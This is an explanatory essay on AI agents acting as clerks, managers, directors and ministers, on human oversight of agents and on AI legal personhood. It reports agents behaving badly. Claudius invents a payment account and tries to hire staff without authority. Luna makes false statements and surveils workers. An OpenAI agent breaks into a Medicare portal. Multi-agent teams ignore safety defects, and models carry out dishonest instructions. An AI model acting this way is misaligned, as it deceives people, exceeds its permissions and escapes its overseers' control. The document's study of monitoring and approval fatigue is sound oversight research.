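| Manager | Prices, suppliers, staff and their tasks | The same, over a wider range of decisions | Not as an employee, and some laws reserve dismissals for humans |
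| Director | Strategy, major deals and who runs the company | Care and loyalty to the company, including keeping watch over it | Generally no |
| Minister or official | Public contracts, permits and policy | To stay within legal powers and act fairly | Generally no, though some statutes let programs decide in an official's name |

An employment contract needs a person on each side, so an agent cannot be an employee. An employer can still give it most of a clerk's desk work without anyone's permission, except in licensed occupations such as pharmacy. In law, the agent is a tool with delegated authority. It owes no duties, and the employer is responsible for its work under the ordinary rules of attribution.

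A manager also decides what other people do. No general rule requires managers to be human, but legislators have begun to reserve particular decisions for humans. Under the European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024, only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone who works through an app, such as a courier. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law. California's legislature passed a broader bill in 2025 that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss staff, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

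### Project Vend

In early 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, called it the owner of a vending machine and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

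Claudius owned nothing. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge and secretly acted as its wholesaler, and its email tool could not send real emails. The trial lasted about a month, according to Al-Sibai, and the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. After one of them questioned the discount, it announced the end of discount codes but was offering them again within days.

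Other failures were stranger. For a time Claudius told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. On 31 March it invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods in person while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the agent, Claudius, got customer-tracking software, a display of what each item had cost and a better way to search for suppliers. It still had no means of paying, so it had to ask a human before it bought anything. Claudius therefore acted as a manager in setting prices but only as a clerk in buying stock.

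Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent named Seymour Cash with the title of chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. They ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots, so review by a near-copy is a weak safeguard even when the reviewer is senior.

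Procedure worked better than hierarchy. Anthropic made Claudius research the price and delivery time before answering a request, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic delivery times. A third agent, which designed and ordered branded clothing, also did well, and Anthropic thinks the clear division of work helped. Losing weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

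Many of the remaining mistakes concerned what the agents' positions allowed them to do. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 federal law bans onion futures. When another employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's legal minimum. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, one employee claimed, without evidence, to speak for a whole department. Claudius then announced that a man called Mihir had been elected the actual head of the business, and the humans in charge had to give the post back to Cash.

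Anthropic's staff were playing tricks, but customers elsewhere might do the same for money. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal had a chance to try tricks of their own when Anthropic installed a machine in their newsroom, and that trial lost more than $1,000, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon Labs then opened a shop to the public. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease in San Francisco and gave $100,000 and a company card to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company told Luna to open a shop and make a profit. Since Andon Market opened in April 2026, Luna has picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and watched the shop through security cameras.

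Luna also recruited the staff. Claw Times reports that it had job advertisements online within five minutes of starting. According to Particle News, it confirmed in interviews that it was an AI when candidates asked, but did not always volunteer this at the start of a call. It left the shop without staff on its second day. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, relies on press reports that Luna made false statements, monitored workers and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

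Descriptions of Luna's power vary. Bloomberg Law's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) treats it as effectively the chief executive. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna called itself the owner but also said that Andon Labs fully owned the shop. According to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson says the company's businesses have zero human "decision-makers". Andon Labs itself still employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay.

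The first dismissal, in August, showed how the company and its agent divide the work. An employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier, but the policy had dropped out of its memory, so Luna responded with warnings and extra training. Stan reports that Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal only after this, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. *On Running a Real Business*, an earlier post in Luna's name on the shop's website, had described its power more strongly. Asked there whether it could fire employees, Luna answered "technically yes".

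Petersson thinks a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. He still worries about what comes next because, he told Inc. in an interview, developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*). Luna was also hasty in choosing a replacement for the worker it had just fired for unreliability, recommending a candidate who had missed the first interview.

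By September, Luna's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and its sales were far below its computing costs, according to press reports in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The true loss is probably larger. Particle News puts the rent at roughly $7,500 a month, so five months' rent alone would account for most of the $40,000, before any wages, stock or computing. Andon Labs must be paying for some of this separately. One visiting reporter found that humans still had to approve Luna's decisions. Felix Carson, a clerk, compared his job to running the shop himself while an AI goes through a checklist, though he also called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

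These accounts are compatible if one separates making a decision from giving it legal effect. Luna proposes most of what happens in the shop. Andon Labs carries out the acts that create or end significant legal obligations, such as signing the lease and hiring or dismissing a clerk. A company could go through the same formalities without reading anything, and its arrangement would look identical on paper.

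The company's café in Stockholm opened the same month under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged the electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs blames the limit on how much text the model can process at once, which causes it to lose track of earlier orders. In about a month the café spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and sold $5,700 worth of goods. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days in November, and that Mona's computing often cost at least as much as the day's takings.

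Losses at two novelty businesses are weak evidence of what agents can do now, because AI companies have released stronger models since the spring and many human-run cafés also fail. Mona's successes raise a more lasting problem, because an agent that has opened accounts, obtained permits and hired people is harder to remove than one that only reorders milk. Somebody has to find all those arrangements and take them over.

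In September, Andon Labs released a preview of Pion, a platform that gives customers' agents email, phone and banking so that the agents can run companies. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a contest between AI-run online businesses, lists ventures such as Same Day Funeral Programs, which had made two sales and lost $503. A Pion customer would be the legal employer of anyone its agent recruited, but might not review a dismissal as Andon Labs did.

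### Directors

Under Section 141 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs most large American companies, a board directs the corporation's business. Subsection (b) requires every director to be a natural person (a human being). Germany and Australia have similar rules. Britain requires at least one human director but allows companies to fill other seats. In France, a company may sit on a board if it names a human representative, who bears the same liability as a director. An AI agent is neither a human nor a company, so it cannot be a director under any of these laws.

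One reason to require human directors is that directors' duties depend on sanctions. A court can order a careless or disloyal director to pay damages, send her to prison for fraud or, in some countries, ban her from running companies. Directors must also use their own judgement, so they generally cannot send someone else to vote for them. And if companies can be directors of one another, it is hard to find out who is really in control.

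Some scholars would let companies serve as directors. Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson, two American law professors, argue in *Outsourcing the Board* (2018) that a professional firm could do the job better than a part-time individual because it would have more expertise, a reputation to protect and more money to pay shareholders' claims. At most, the point about expertise applies to an AI agent, since it has no money and is not harmed by a bad reputation.

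The requirement that directors be human does not stop a director from asking an agent for advice before every meeting and following it each time. The board may also leave daily business to executives who do the same. An agent could then run the company in practice, with humans formally approving its decisions.

Delaware law discourages directors from approving whatever an AI agent proposes, though not very strongly. In 1980 the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, approved its sale after a two-hour meeting. They relied on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and had not read the agreement. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) the state's supreme court found them grossly negligent. A director who defers to an agent in this way would be in much the same position. But the legislature reacted by letting companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and many did.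 Such a director may therefore breach her duty and owe no damages, as long as she was loyal and acted in good faith.

A related provision, section 141(e), protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or carefully chosen experts. Because it refers to persons, an agent's own advice may not qualify, though a report that an employee prepares with an agent's help probably does if she vouches for it. Boards therefore have some reason to get an agent's advice through a human expert.

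Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced in 2014 that a program called VITAL had joined its board. VITAL was not legally a director. The human directors had agreed not to make any investment the program did not support, which gave it an effective veto, but they could have cancelled the agreement at any time. In 2024, Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company gave an AI system called Aiden Insight a smaller role, as a board observer without a vote.

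In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that an AI system called SKAI had become a board member with full voting rights. The fund holds the state's stakes in the national railway and in oil and uranium companies. The prime minister chairs the board and the government is the only shareholder, so humans can outvote SKAI and remove it. Kazakhstan's general law on joint-stock companies reserves board seats for natural persons. Unless a special rule for the fund overrides that law, a decision that passed only because of SKAI's vote could be challenged. The safe course is to treat SKAI's vote as advice and make sure that enough human members agree to pass each decision without it. SKAI would then have the influence of a consultant whose opinion is recorded in the minutes.

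### Ministers and officials

Public offices usually require a human too, but some legislatures let software make some official decisions. Australia's Migration Act allows the responsible minister to arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions, which then count as the minister's own. In Germany, an authority may issue a fully automated decision if a statute permits it and the matter leaves no room for discretion. A program can therefore calculate a fixed fee, but not choose the best of five bids to build a hospital, because that involves too much judgement.

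Without such a statute, a program's output may have no legal force. In 2014 the Australian tax office sent a man called Pintarich a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive the interest on his tax debt if he paid a lump sum of about A$839,000. He paid, but the office later told him that the letter was a mistake and he still owed the interest. In 2018 a majority of the Federal Court sided with the tax office because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest. The tax office therefore did not have to keep the apparent promise in its letter, whereas Air Canada was held responsible for what its chatbot told a customer.

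In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement and promised that it would make public tenders "100% free of corruption". A video address by Diella played in parliament a week later, while opposition members protested. The state's information agency, AKSHI, had built Diella with Microsoft, and it began that January as a virtual assistant on the government's website for public services.

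Under Albania's constitution, a minister must be eligible for parliament, which means being an adult citizen. The president's decree avoided this requirement by making Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, Diella, so he held the legal authority. Rama said ministries would hand over decisions on tenders step by step. When he announced the appointment, the government did not explain how people would supervise Diella or stop someone from manipulating it.

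That omission soon looked serious. In December 2025 AKSHI's director and her deputy were under house arrest while prosecutors investigated whether they had rigged tenders. The allegations concerned human conduct, not decisions by Diella, and had not been proven. Still, officials who control a program's data and instructions can influence every contract it awards, even if the software itself is unbiased. To prevent corruption, outsiders would need to inspect the software and compare its choices with the bids.

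### For and against giving agents titles

A title can make an agent's influence visible. An agent without one might draft every recommendation that a board approves without the shareholders knowing. If the minutes record SKAI's view separately, an auditor can check how its advice turned out and whether the other directors ever disagreed. A position also gives the agent a list of permitted decisions and a person who reviews them. Claudius might not have tried to recruit a guard if its written role had said it could not hire.

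A company can keep minutes of an agent's advice, restrict its tools and appoint a reviewer while calling the agent software rather than giving it a title. The title "minister" added nothing to Diella's legal powers. If it leads people to think that a new and incorruptible official is in charge, they may pay less attention to the humans who run the program.

Critics object that giving AI agents official titles lets people avoid blame, because nobody can punish the agent. A human minister who steers a contract to a friend risks prison and losing the next election. If software holds the title, the official who chose its criteria can blame the machine for the result. Andon Market shows how easily credit or blame can shift. Pirate Wires quotes Andon Labs's announcement that "an AI boss has fired a human employee", although humans had prompted, checked and carried out the dismissal. Andon Labs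 published those details itself and remained responsible as the employer, but a company that feared a lawsuit would have a strong reason to publish only the announcement.

Following the French rule for companies on boards, the law could require any organisation that gives an agent a title to name a human who answers for the agent's decisions as if she had made them. Albania's decree comes close by naming Rama, but a prime minister cannot study each tender, and political responsibility for a program does little for a builder who has wrongly lost a contract. The person named would need the time, the information and the power to refuse what the agent proposes, or she would be blamed for decisions she had no real chance to stop.

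### The agent as clerk and as manager

Suppose the agent in the purchasing case is a clerk. The owner picks the suppliers, the agent reorders from them, and any order above $5,000 waits for her approval. She would then see the $60,000 order and could reject it before the shop is bound. The accusation should not arise either, since a clerk doesn't need to post in public.

As a manager, the agent would choose the suppliers, set the spending limits and handle publicity. A $5,000 limit it set for itself would offer little protection, because the agent could lose track of it, as Luna did with its own attendance policy for months, or raise it. The misleading page would have to fool only the agent, because nobody else checks the order. The shop would also find it harder to get out of the contract, because a large order would surprise a supplier less if it came from an agent the shop calls its manager.

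A manager can delegate, so the agent might instead tell a human shop assistant to post the accusation. If she posts it without checking, the shop, as her employer, is probably liable for her carelessness, so the rival has a much easier claim than if the agent had posted it itself.

The assistant would also be personally liable, even though the idea came from software and she may have feared for her job if she refused. A shop that puts an agent in charge of people should therefore tell them which instructions they are free to ignore. Carson decided this for himself at Andon Market, where he sometimes stays on the sales floor when Luna sends him to check something in the back.

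## Whether human supervisors can oversee agents

Most roles for AI agents come with a human supervisor. Andon Labs reviewed Luna's proposal to dismiss a clerk, and Albania's decree put the prime minister in charge of Diella. An organisation can easily name a supervisor, but she can oversee the agent only if she has information about what it is doing, understands that information, has time to think about it and has the power to stop the agent.

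### Information, understanding, time and power

A person can be listed on an organisation chart as an agent's supervisor and still lack the information, understanding, time or power to oversee it. A shop owner who reads only her purchasing agent's weekly summary lacks information, because the agent will leave out any mistake it has not noticed. If she gets the full log but cannot read the code in it, she lacks understanding. A purchasing director who understands every order but spends the day in meetings lacks time, and a clerk who watches a bad order go through but may not cancel it lacks power.

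The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires something close to these four conditions. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must be able to monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article does not specify how much time they must have.

Time is the easiest condition to check in advance. Suppose an agent takes 400 actions a day and a supervisor needs two minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take her 13 hours and 20 minutes. In an eight-hour day without breaks, she could review 240 and leave 160 unread, or spend only 72 seconds on each. An owner who can spare only half an hour would get through 15, less than 4%. The shop could hire two full-time reviewers, but they would probably cost more than the human buyer the agent replaced.

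### The moral crumple zone

A supervisor who could not have prevented a mistake may still take the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this position the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, then stalled the plane. Much of the public discussion afterwards focused on their errors rather than on the automation that had left them so little practice.

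Other cases are less clear-cut. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on her phone. She could have braked, so she had some control. But Uber had cut its crews from two people in each test car to one, and federal investigators criticised the company for doing too little to stop drivers' attention from drifting when a machine does most of the driving. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and got three years' probation.

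An approval button can put an office worker in a similar position. If she approves 400 actions in an eight-hour day, she has an average of 72 seconds to review each one. If one of them ruins a customer, the log will make the approval easy to trace to her because it records her name and the time of her click, but it won't show how long she had to review the action.

### How people use the approval button

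Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and with agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. New users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners.

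These users seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. That can be a sensible way to supervise, but only if someone is watching. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest ran for more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long. The data also don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* points out that some users may simply have been adjusting the settings to their taste, since Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default.

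An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) tested whether human approval catches an agent's mistakes. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

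Anthropic sells the automated reviewer, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Real users might also do better than the testers, who were not protecting their own work. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The supervisor in the 400-action example would get more than fifty requests in a single morning.

People pay more attention to some approval requests than others. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for a single action, but they reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting a task. Part of the difference must be that most single actions are harmless. But a plan describes the whole task in ordinary language, so a user can compare it with what she wanted, whereas a single command may mean little to her.

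### Supervisors who would rather not know

A supervisor can meet all four conditions and still prefer not to look closely at what an agent does. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied this in experiments with more than 8,000 people. In the main task, participants saw a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number. About 95% of those who reported the roll themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote explicit rules for a machine to report it for them. Among those who only set the machine's goal, on a dial from accuracy to profit, 12% to 16% were honest.

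The dial let people get a dishonest result without telling the machine to lie. A shop owner who tells her agent to "get the lowest price, whatever it takes" can do much the same, particularly if she never reads its messages to suppliers. If an approval screen showed her the false claim the agent was about to make, she would have to approve or reject it.

Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions for human helpers and language models. The human helpers carried out fully dishonest instructions in roughly 25% to 40% of cases, compared with roughly 60% to 95% for the models. Explicitly banning the particular kind of cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually did not end it. The models, GPT-4 and others from 2023 and 2024, are now several generations old, so current models may refuse more often. The results from the dial are less dated because they concern what people choose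 when a machine gives them distance from the act.

### Supervising a team of agents

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents will watch each other when a person cannot watch them all. They used five of Anthropic's Claude models. A single agent, or a team of one manager and eight programmers, had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

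The software had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money. In the test group, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 a patient.

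With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different task.

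Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in bystanders who each assume that someone else will help. Each programmer was assigned one part of the software. The teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, and when an agent on a team noticed that the program was missing sick patients, it was more likely to leave the problem alone. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted statistically for 84% of the gap, but these behaviours were not randomly assigned, so the figure does not prove that they caused it. The same differences explained much less on the news task.

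Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system did not reliably help either. On the sepsis task, it worked better to appoint a safety lead, a programmer that the manager made responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change any file. In another version, the manager also wrote a document setting out what a safe system required. The table gives the average improvement over an ordinary team, in percentage points.

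| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Misinformation avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The lead had a duty to check the whole program and the power to repair it, whereas human supervisors often have the duty without the power. But adding a lead alone made almost no difference on the news task, so appointing one does not always help.

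Agents that act for different people have further problems. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving a whole group with teams in which each person had their own agent. Its 77 scenarios included a computing budget shared by several researchers, a full clinic calendar and group food orders. The separate agents did worse in all four settings. With the shared computing budget, separate agents running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single agent. As those teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% to 10%.

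In the food orders and group bookings, one person made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases the message had not reached its working memory when it paid. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders to test possible fixes. Allowing only a lead agent to pay made little difference. With Opus 5, the agents honoured the request in 47% of the reruns, compared with 46% when nothing was changed. Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73%. The lead agent had the power to get the order right but lacked the information, and a manager who signs off before reading the messages would have the same problem.

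### The Medicare portal

The breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 shows how a company can be answerable for an agent it did not oversee in time. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was assigned to research medical spending. It broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. This happened early on 19 June, Australian time, which was late morning at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco.

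| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a public inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |

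The damage was small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, said the data consisted of aggregated statistics and included no one's medical records. The government also had no trouble finding someone to answer for the agent. OpenAI had reported itself, and later apologised and promised an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

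None of this amounted to oversight, because nobody stopped or corrected the agent in time. OpenAI must have had a record, since its staff found the breach in a later review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". At two minutes per run, one person reading nonstop would need about 3,800 years to get through a billion runs. OpenAI had the information and the power to stop the agent, but human readers alone could not have had time to review so many runs.

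On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly.

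A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been obliged to report within three days of documenting the breach, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August instead of 10 September, but the 54 days before OpenAI documented it would have stayed the same. Another recommendation, a new offence for AI developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm, might do more to shorten that earlier period, because it would give developers a reason to look for problems sooner.

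### Four ways to review an agent's work

A company can have a person approve every action, or only those above some threshold. It can also review the results after the agent acts, or use a second agent as the reviewer. The table applies each design to the purchasing case.

| Design | Main cost | What it tends to miss | The $60,000 order | The false accusation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Over 13 hours for 400 actions | Errors late in a long queue | Visible, but easy to approve by habit | Visible, but the owner may believe it |
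| Approval above a threshold | A few minutes a day | Harm from cheap actions | Caught, if the supplier's total counts | Missed, if only money counts |
| Review afterwards | As much time as the owner chooses | Anything irreversible | Found too late | Found late, but removable |
| Second agent as reviewer | Computing fees and false alarms | Mistakes that both agents make | Probably caught, if it sees the invoice total | Possibly caught |

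Anthropic's experiment suggests that requiring approval for each action becomes a weaker safeguard with every request, although it looks the safest in theory. It suits an agent that takes five actions a day. With a busy purchasing agent, the owner would mostly click "approve" without careful review and end up in a moral crumple zone, blamed for mistakes they had little control over.

Reviewing only orders above a threshold saves most of that time. If four of the 400 actions are orders above $5,000, the owner can review them in eight minutes, and an order for $60,000 will stand out. As with an AP2 mandate, the order total should come from the supplier's system, because an agent that has confused bottles with cases will report the $60,000 order as $5,000, which is too low to trigger a review. The owner should also review public posts, whatever they cost.

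Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards works for mistakes that someone can reverse. The shop cannot return the oil, so an owner who finds the order on Friday can only try to get out of the contract. She can take down the accusation, though. If the rival loses its $600,000 evenly over twelve weeks, removing the post after one week would prevent $550,000 of the loss. But she has to find the post first, and if she reads a random 40 of the day's 400 actions, she has a 10% chance of seeing it.

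A second agent can check all 400 actions without getting tired. In Anthropic's experiment, the human testers refused only six dangerous commands that the automated reviewer had let through, so adding human approval would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. But the reviewer sometimes blocks harmless work, and at Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions include a refusal. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

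The automated reviewer probably did better than the unreliable reviewing agents of Srinivasan and colleagues because its task was easier. Anthropic's reviewer had to recognise a plainly dangerous command, while the agents on the sepsis task had to judge how much money a life was worth. In the purchasing case, comparing an invoice with a $5,000 limit is the easier kind of task, and judging whether an accusation is true is much harder. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the buyer may also share its blind spots, as Claudius and its boss did in Project Vend, so a web page that misleads one may mislead the other.

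The shop would do best to combine these designs. A second agent could check every action, and the owner could approve orders above $5,000 and anything the agent would publish. Reviewing four large orders and two posts would take her 12 minutes a day. She would see both the $60,000 order and the accusation in time to stop them, and her screen should include the accusation's source. She might not know whether the rival sells sunflower oil as olive oil, but she could see that the claim came from a competitor's sales page, which is reason enough not to publish it.

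## Legal personhood as a bundle of separate powers

In all the roles described so far, any money an agent handles belongs to someone else, so the rival supplier in the purchasing case can collect only from the shop. Legal personhood could change this, because a legal person can own money and lose it in a lawsuit. Personhood combines several powers (owning property, making contracts, suing and voting) with protection from harm and liability to lawsuits and punishment. Existing persons hold these in different combinations. A company, for example, can own a house but cannot vote for a president. People nevertheless often argue about personhood as if an entity must have all of it or none.

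### Natural and juristic persons

A natural person is a human being and has that status from birth. A juristic person is an entity to which the law gives rights and duties, such as a company, a city or a university. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, Chesterman (2020) thinks most states could make AI systems juristic persons, but doubts that they should.

The usual definition comes from the American lawyer John Chipman Gray, who wrote in 1909 that a person is a subject of legal rights and duties, and thought that having either was enough. By his definition, an agent with legal duties and no rights, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, would be a person. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman 2026) explains why this definition fits badly with present law. If rights protect choices, as one theory holds, a newborn baby has none, yet the law treats her as a person.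 A rival theory holds that rights protect interests, which gives a dog a right not to suffer cruelty, but American courts have refused to treat animals as persons.

In *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019), the legal philosopher Visa Kurki presents a bundle theory that treats personhood as a cluster of "incidents". Passive incidents protect their holder, and include bodily safety, the capacity to own property and freedom from being owned. Active incidents are the capacity to perform legal acts, such as signing a contract, and liability for crimes and torts. Under this theory, no single incident is necessary or sufficient for personhood, and there is no exact point at which adding incidents makes the holder a person.

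Slavery in the United States imposed criminal liability on enslaved people while denying them almost all legal rights. In *United States v. Amy* (1859), Chief Justice Roger Taney held that an enslaved woman could be prosecuted as a "person" under a law against stealing mail, even though she was also legally property.

Some of these powers are of little use alone. Chesterman points out that a defendant can pay damages only if it can own property. An owner must also be able to sue a person who steals its property. The power to make contracts would add less for an AI agent, because the law already treats orders the agent places as the user's own. Criminal punishment would also add little. A fine would deter a program only if the program were pursuing money, and a regulator can recall a dangerous product without a criminal conviction.

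### Usefulness and moral worth

The American law professor Lawrence Solum opened the modern debate with *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992). He asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, who manages property for someone else's benefit, and whether it could claim constitutional rights. One objection to an AI trustee was that it could not compensate anyone for its mistakes. Solum suggested that it could carry insurance.

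Solum's two questions correspond to what Chesterman calls instrumental and inherent reasons for personhood. An instrumental reason is that the status would be useful to other people, for example by giving an injured person someone to sue. An inherent reason is that the entity deserves recognition because of what it is, as a human being does. Chesterman finds that arguments for AI personhood often begin with usefulness and then rely on the machine's resemblance to a human. He cites Neil Richards and William Smart, who call this the "android fallacy". In experiments, people readily attributed moral sense to a machine if it had a name or a humanlike face.

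The purpose of granting personhood affects which powers the bundle should contain. If the purpose is to pay victims, the agent needs property, and a court must be able to take that property and close the agent down. If the purpose is to protect a conscious being, the agent needs a defence against being closed down. A law written for both purposes could leave victims with a judgment they cannot enforce.

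### What older models granted

Supporters of AI personhood often point to non-human persons and to other arrangements that gave an entity some of a person's powers. The table compares four such entities, none of which could vote in public elections.

| | Roman slave with a fund | Ship | Whanganui River | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns property | No, the fund was the master's | No | Yes | Yes |
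| Makes contracts | Yes, at the master's risk | No | Through guardians | Through its officers |
| Sues | No | No | Through guardians | Yes |
| Answers lawsuits | No, the master did | Yes, in form | Through guardians | Yes |
| Faces punishment | Yes, often brutal | Forfeiture | Untested | Fines and closure |
| Has protection | Very little | Only as property | Yes | Mainly for its property |
| Who pays | The master, usually up to the fund | The owner, at least up to the ship's value | The river's own assets | The company, while unpaid creditors bear the rest |

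Roman slaves could not own anything, but a master could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave to trade with. Suppose the fund held 10,000 sesterces and the slave bought wine for 15,000. The seller could sue the master but would usually recover at most 10,000, less anything the slave owed the master. But if the master had authorised the purchase, he owed the full price. If the slave committed a wrong such as theft, the master could pay the damages or hand the slave over to the victim.

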